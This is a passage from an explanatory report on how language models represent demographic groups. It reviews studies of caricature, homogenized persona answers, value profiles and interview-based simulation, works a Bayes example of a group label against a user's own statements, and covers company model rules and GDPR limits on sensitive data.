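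The researchers used six measures of similarity to check whether each model was closer to the real members or to the imitators. For the question of what it is like to be a member of the group in America, this gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to the imitators in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. This effect hardly appeared in tasks such as judging whether a message is toxic.

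Wang and colleagues' explanation is that writers rarely state their own identity, so text that names a group often comes from outsiders. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person might imagine that impaired vision shapes every opinion this way. A model with a perfect variance ratio could still make this mistake.

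The researchers measured variety in text by calculating the share of words and word pairs in each response that appeared in fewer than 5% of the other 99 responses for the same group. They also compared the responses' meanings and sorted the responses into five categories. The models' responses were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. GPT-4's 100 responses to a question typically covered only three of the five categories. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote complaints about others ignoring their pronouns, while one real participant explained that they use both "he" and "they".

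More randomness doesn't fix this. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, it eventually used a larger share of rare words than people do. By then it was writing nonsense, and it still scored below people on the other three measures of variety. The random noise that improved Wang, Zhou and colleagues' simulated population, described earlier, carries a similar risk.

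Wang and colleagues blame the lost variety partly on the standard training objective, which rewards models for producing likely text, and expect the problem to persist as long as developers use that objective. But as the 60/40 example showed, the training loss is lowest when the model reproduces the real proportions, including minority answers. Later tuning is a more likely cause, since Santurkar and colleagues found that it made a model put nearly all its probability on one option. Powdthavee's results show that newer models still have the problem.

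Other tests of free text give similar results. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT's word associations were more alike within a group than people's were. Making the personas more individual reduced the similarity, but not to the human level. *Shachi* (2025) describes CoMPosT, a two-step test for caricature. It first checks whether a persona's text can be told apart from the model's default text, then measures how strongly the text exaggerates features associated with the persona. The first step helps identify models that avoid caricature only because they ignore the persona, and so fail to represent it.

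### How answers go together

OpinionGPT matched groups' answers to individual questions more closely than a persona prompt did, but it was slightly worse at reproducing which answers go together. Williams and colleagues compared how well the two methods reproduced these patterns using ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, and 175 questions whose options form a scale. For every pair of questions, they calculated whether groups that score high on one also score high on the other.

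Suppose three groups' average ratings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the importance of family, and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for respect for authority. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is 1. If a model reproduces the family ratings but reverses the order of the authority ratings, its correlation is −1, even though its average over the three groups is correct for both questions.

With 175 questions there are 15,225 such correlations. Williams and colleagues compared the model's full set with the human one:

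| | Match with the human pattern (1 is perfect) | Typical error in a correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompt | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Survey with group averages shuffled | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| One half of the survey against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Both methods scored better than shuffled data, but far closer to it than to real people. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, the match rose to 0.240 for the persona prompt and fell to −0.018 for OpinionGPT.

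The two methods also made opposite errors in how much answers varied within a group. The persona prompt produced too little variation, and on 6 to 17 of the 193 original questions, depending on the group, the model gave the same answer every time. OpinionGPT often produced more disagreement within a group than really exists, which would push the variance ratio above 1.

These correlations are between groups, not individuals, so they can show that a model misplaces Germans relative to Americans, but not that it gives one simulated person an implausible combination of answers, such as being an atheist and going to church every week. Detecting that requires complete sets of answers from simulated individuals, like those Kumagae and Kaneko compared with real respondents. Williams and colleagues also used only Phi-3 Mini, a very small model. Reversing the order of the answer options moved its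 average answer by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they had to average over both orders. A better model might reproduce more of the pattern.

### Tests for demeaning associations

None of these measures detects the demeaning associations described earlier, such as a patronizing tone toward older people, so researchers test for them separately. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". They found that models, like people, tend to favor their own group and disparage others. Other tests use questions that can be answered only by relying on prejudice. For example, Elle's study of reward models used the question of whether the Christian or the Muslim planted the bomb.

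These tests can reveal hostility that no survey question would bring out. But they mostly detect negative content, so they can miss stereotypes that aren't insults. For example, Lutz and colleagues found that models sometimes switched to another language when simulating Hispanic people, which fits the stereotype of them as perpetual foreigners.

A good score is also weak evidence of group alignment. A model that ignores religion would always pass the question about the bomb, but a group-aligned model has to use religion when it predicts opinions on assisted dying and ignore it when it judges who committed a crime. *When Synthetic Users Fail* makes a related distinction between attaching a negative label to a group and treating group membership as more predictive of opinions than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stereotyped more in the second sense than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so developers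 can't assume that a more capable model will do so less.

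## Deciding between a group label and evidence about the person

Suppose the assistant has both the demographic note about the woman in Alabama and a record of what she said in earlier conversations. Its designer can have it adapt to the note, to her statements, to both, or to neither.

An assistant that doesn't adapt to a user can't guess wrong about her, but its defaults still suit some groups better than others. A developer can reduce this problem by changing the default for everybody, for example by presenting both sides of contested issues, which lowered approval only slightly in Stray and colleagues' tests. Changing the default doesn't help when the right answer depends on the user, as it does for questions about taking ibuprofen daily.

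A group label is useful mainly at the start, when the assistant has no other information about the user. But it is usually a weak clue, and models often give it too much weight. A defender of labels can reply that a weak clue is still better than none, provided the model gives it no more weight than it deserves and drops it when the user contradicts it.

Her own statements reveal more about her, but they can be more private. A note that she thinks doctors kept her late husband alive too long is more intimate than the word "Baptist". *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) warns that people could manipulate someone's politics with a system that knows that person's values. Letting her read, correct and delete the notes would protect her privacy better, but it wouldn't stop a company from exploiting the notes she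 keeps.

Combining the group label with evidence about the person should in principle predict best, because it uses all the available information. But the label may change how the model interprets the evidence. If a Baptist says that patients should decide, the model might take this to mean only that they may refuse treatment. A designer can check for this by removing the label to see whether the answers change and, if they do, which answers are more accurate.

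### Value profiles

A value profile is a short description of someone's values in ordinary language. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the profile from some of a person's past ratings or survey answers. The researchers train a second model to predict the person's other answers from the profile. On a toxicity dataset, one profile included "High tolerance for offensive language" and another "Sensitivity to potential harm".

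The researchers compared profiles with demographics and with the past answers themselves. For each, they calculated

usable information = loss without information about the person − loss with it,

where the loss is the −log probability from supervised fine-tuning, averaged over the person's real answers. They trained a separate predictor for each kind of information and tested it on people who weren't in the training data.

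Past answers were the most informative, followed by value profiles and then demographics. On the four largest datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the answers they came from. Demographics usually added little, even when the model received all the recorded attributes together.

Demographics predicted better than value profiles only on OpinionQA. Its demographic attributes include political affiliation, which is close to being an opinion itself, so the result is weak evidence for using age, race or education. Profiles and demographics together generally predicted best, so the labels contained some information the profiles missed.

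Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups by their values. On toxicity, two groups, roughly the tolerant and the sensitive, kept 60% of the usable information. With four groups, each had a similar mix of demographics. On OpinionQA, the groups largely reproduced the divide between liberals and conservatives, although the method had no demographic data. This suggests that the method can find a demographic divide without assuming there always is one.

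A profile is still a guess, because several sets of values can explain the same answers, as with the two Baptists who opposed assisted dying for different reasons. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles, which is easier with a written description than with a list of numbers inside a model.

### Reasoning from a person's other opinions

Jiang and colleagues tested whether models can work out a person's values from statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". They converted the World Values Survey answers of 93,279 people into statements like this one, then had models predict the answers of 800 of them to other questions. The table shows the results for a simplified version of the task, which groups similar answers such as "very secure" and "quite secure". They trained Llama 3.1 8B on other people's answers, separately for each kind of information:

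| Information about the person | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | – |
| Demographics | 60.3% | 67.4% |
| 50 statements | 60.6% | – |
| 200 statements | 63.5% | 73.5% |

Even with 200 statements about the person, GPT-4o was less accurate than always choosing the most common answer worldwide, which would score 65.0%. When the researchers kept the finer distinctions between answers, GPT-4o was more accurate given the person's demographics (40.7%) than given 200 statements (35.6%).

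GPT-4o is an old model, but the trained Llama was smaller and did much better, so the statements contained information that GPT-4o couldn't use. A designer who replaces labels with evidence has to check that the model can interpret that evidence, or train it to. Berdoz and colleagues went further and trained a separate model on each person's answers, which would be expensive for an assistant with millions of users.

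### Interviews and later tests

The best-known evidence for using data about individuals comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans about their lives and views for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey.

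People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also asked them again two weeks later. In the original results, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) summarizes, simulations based on interviews were about 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, compared with about 70% for simulations based on demographics. A revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports these accuracies:

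| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographics was barely better than guessing the most common answer, while the interview added 9 points. An assistant might not need two hours of conversation, because accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers removed a random 80% of each interview. But a short self-description didn't help at all, so it matters what the information covers as well as who it comes from.

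Using interviews and survey answers together also reduced stereotyping. Simulations based on both agreed with the real person 3.6 points more often than with a prediction from a few demographic attributes. Simulations based on the self-written paragraph agreed with the demographic prediction 15.6 points more often than with the person. The accuracy gap between political groups shrank from 7.9 points when simulations used demographics to 5.2 when they used interviews and surveys, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9.

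Part of the improvement came from looking up answers in the interviews, which directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. This makes the study a weaker test of understanding, but an assistant should remember what a user has said.

Later evidence shows that individual data doesn't always help. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared its predictions with the person's real responses in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. On a scale where 1 is perfect, accuracy was 0.748 with all the answers, 0.746 with demographics alone and 0.734 with no information about the person. The correlation between predicted and real responses rose from 0.145 with demographics alone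 to 0.197 with all the answers, but remained weak.

These results can both be right if evidence about a person helps mainly when it is relevant to the question. Park and colleagues' interviews covered many of the same subjects as the survey, including politics, religion and family. Most of the answers in Peng and colleagues' data were about personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and the new studies often had little to do with these. Even in Park and colleagues' study, interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions of what people did in economic games with real money. The two papers also used different models and scores, so relevance may not explain the whole difference.

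Evidence about a person helps only if it is true of that person. Conversations reduced homogenization in Zhong and colleagues' tests, but another model had generated most of those conversations.

### How three statements can outweigh a label

Bayes' rule describes how much a new piece of evidence should change an estimate. Suppose the assistant wants to estimate whether the woman in Alabama supports legal assisted dying. For each statement she makes, the rule is

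new odds = old odds × P(statement if she supports it) / P(statement if she opposes it).

The odds are the probability that she supports it divided by the probability that she doesn't. In this made-up example, support is 60% in the whole population and 30% among people with her demographic profile, so the label lowers the starting odds from 1.5 to 0.43.

She then says three things in separate conversations:

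- Patients should have the final say over their treatment. 80% of supporters would say this and 40% of opponents, so the odds double.
- Doctors kept her husband alive too long. 40% of supporters and 10% of opponents would say this about a relative, so the odds quadruple.
- The government should stay out of medical decisions. 60% of supporters and 20% of opponents would say this, so the odds triple.

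Together, the statements multiply the odds by 24. The table shows the estimated probability that she supports assisted dying, including for a model that exaggerates the group's views and starts from 5%:

| | No label | Accurate label | Exaggerated label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she says anything | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| After the first statement | 75% | 46% | 10% |
| After the second | 92% | 77% | 30% |
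| After the third | 97% | 91% | 56% |

The accurate label changes the estimate by 30 points at the start and 6 at the end. If the assistant treats a view as hers only when it is at least 90% sure, the accurate label no longer affects what it does. The exaggerated label still does, because three fairly strong statements have only brought the estimate to about even. A stereotype in the starting estimate can therefore still distort the result after a good deal of evidence, even if the model updates perfectly.

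The calculation assumes that the statements are independent once her view is known. The first and third overlap, since someone who wants patients to decide will often want the government to stay out. If the third adds nothing, the estimate with the accurate label should stay at 77%. The label also matters if her statements are weak evidence of her view or point in opposite directions.

Sometimes a single statement from the user makes the group label irrelevant. Suppose Baptists oppose assisted dying more often than other people only because more of them believe that God alone should end a life. Once a Baptist user says whether she believes this, her being a Baptist adds no information about her view on assisted dying. Asking her about the belief directly would usually be faster than inferring it from clues, and it would let her decline to answer.

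### Whether accuracy is enough

Some people object to judging a person by group membership even if the judgment is right on average. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives. His view allows some use of group statistics, but an assistant that had the woman's three statements and still answered her as a typical Baptist would violate it.

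Sorensen and colleagues make a related argument from luck egalitarianism, the view that people shouldn't be worse off because of circumstances they didn't choose. People don't choose their country of birth, but they can reflect on their values and endorse or reject them, so it may be fairer to represent people by the values they endorse than by demographic group. The argument is stronger against using race or age than against using religion, which many people choose. The paper also acknowledges that unchosen circumstances influence people's values.

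Frederick Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) challenges this contrast, arguing that judgments about individuals also depend on generalizations. The Bayes example supports his point, because inferring her view of assisted dying from what she said about her husband's death depends on how often other people with that view say such things. Still, she can decide what to tell the assistant and correct a misunderstanding, but she can't change what other Baptists think.

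The opposing concern is that a model that treats everyone the same imposes the outlook of the majority, or of the few people who choose its training data and rules. In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) argue that personalization could reduce this problem and make models more useful. They also warn that it could lead to profiling, loss of privacy and reinforced biases, and ask who should set its limits. In an earlier version of the paper, they proposed having laws set the outer limits, letting companies add their own, and letting users adapt a model within both.

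Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that existing technical definitions of fairness can't guarantee that a single general-purpose model is fair to everyone, because there are too many combinations of groups, uses and sensitive attributes. Leaving out demographic information doesn't solve this, since ordinary text is full of clues to it. They recommend testing fairness in specific contexts and involving the people affected. If they are right, a developer can show that an assistant gives men and women equally good salary advice, but not that it is fair in general.

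Some communities want more than a better default. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings its community contributed, and kept control of the data. That system doesn't give moral advice, but a church could similarly write down the principles it wants an assistant to follow. These principles would differ from its members' average survey answer, since a church can teach something most of them don't believe.

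It is hard to decide who speaks for the community. Its leaders may write norms that women, younger members or dissenters reject. Publishing the norms and letting each person choose whether to use the system would reduce this problem, though leaving may be hard for someone whose family expects her to stay. It would also answer much of the objection to group treatment, because people would choose the church's assistant themselves instead of having a company assign them the same norms based on a note in their profiles.

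### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI publishes its intended rules for its models in the Model Spec, whose current version dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part called "consider context carefully" explains how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules so that style can depend more on users' preferences.

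These changes favor evidence about the person, but OpenAI does adapt to one demographic attribute, age. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. Like other group labels, the age limit is imprecise, since some 17-year-olds are more mature than some adults.

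Written rules don't determine how a model will behave. KIberblick notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases.

OpenAI has some evidence that its rules suit most people. It used GPT-5 Thinking to rank responses according to an earlier version of the Spec, and reports that people agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. But a particular group could disagree much more often than the average.

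In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document for its general-access Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". They distinguish helpfulness from simply pleasing the user and want Claude to care about people's deeper interests and intentions. By that standard, telling the woman in Alabama what Baptists usually like to hear would be helpful only if it also served her own interests. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, which lets Claude respond to an individual's circumstances but makes its behavior harder to predict.

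### What EU law requires

For users in the EU, the law limits which labels a company can use. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, unless one of ten exceptions applies. It also covers data about health and sexual orientation, among other things. Age, gender and education aren't on the list, although the regulation's ordinary rules still apply to them.

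The most relevant exception for an assistant is explicit consent. The user has to agree clearly to a specified purpose, such as adapting advice to her religion, and she can withdraw her consent later. Mentioning in a conversation that she is a Baptist doesn't count as consent to build a religious profile of her. Other exceptions cover data a person has manifestly made public and, under certain conditions, scientific research. Even when an exception applies, the company needs one of the legal grounds the GDPR requires for all personal data.

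Replacing the label with evidence about the person doesn't necessarily avoid Article 9 of the GDPR. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the article also covers data that reveals sensitive information indirectly. Under the Lithuanian rule at issue, officials' published declarations named their partners, which could reveal the officials' sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a note that a user prays every morning could count as religious data. A value profile that describes a user as "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade", a phrase from one of Sorensen and colleagues' profiles, could count as political data.

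A community that builds its own system may have more freedom. Article 9 lets a nonprofit with a religious, political, philosophical or trade-union aim process such data about its members and regular contacts as part of its legitimate activities. The nonprofit needs appropriate safeguards and can't disclose the data outside the organization without those people's consent. A church could perhaps rely on this to run an assistant for its members on its own computers, but sending their conversations to an AI company would raise the question of consent again.
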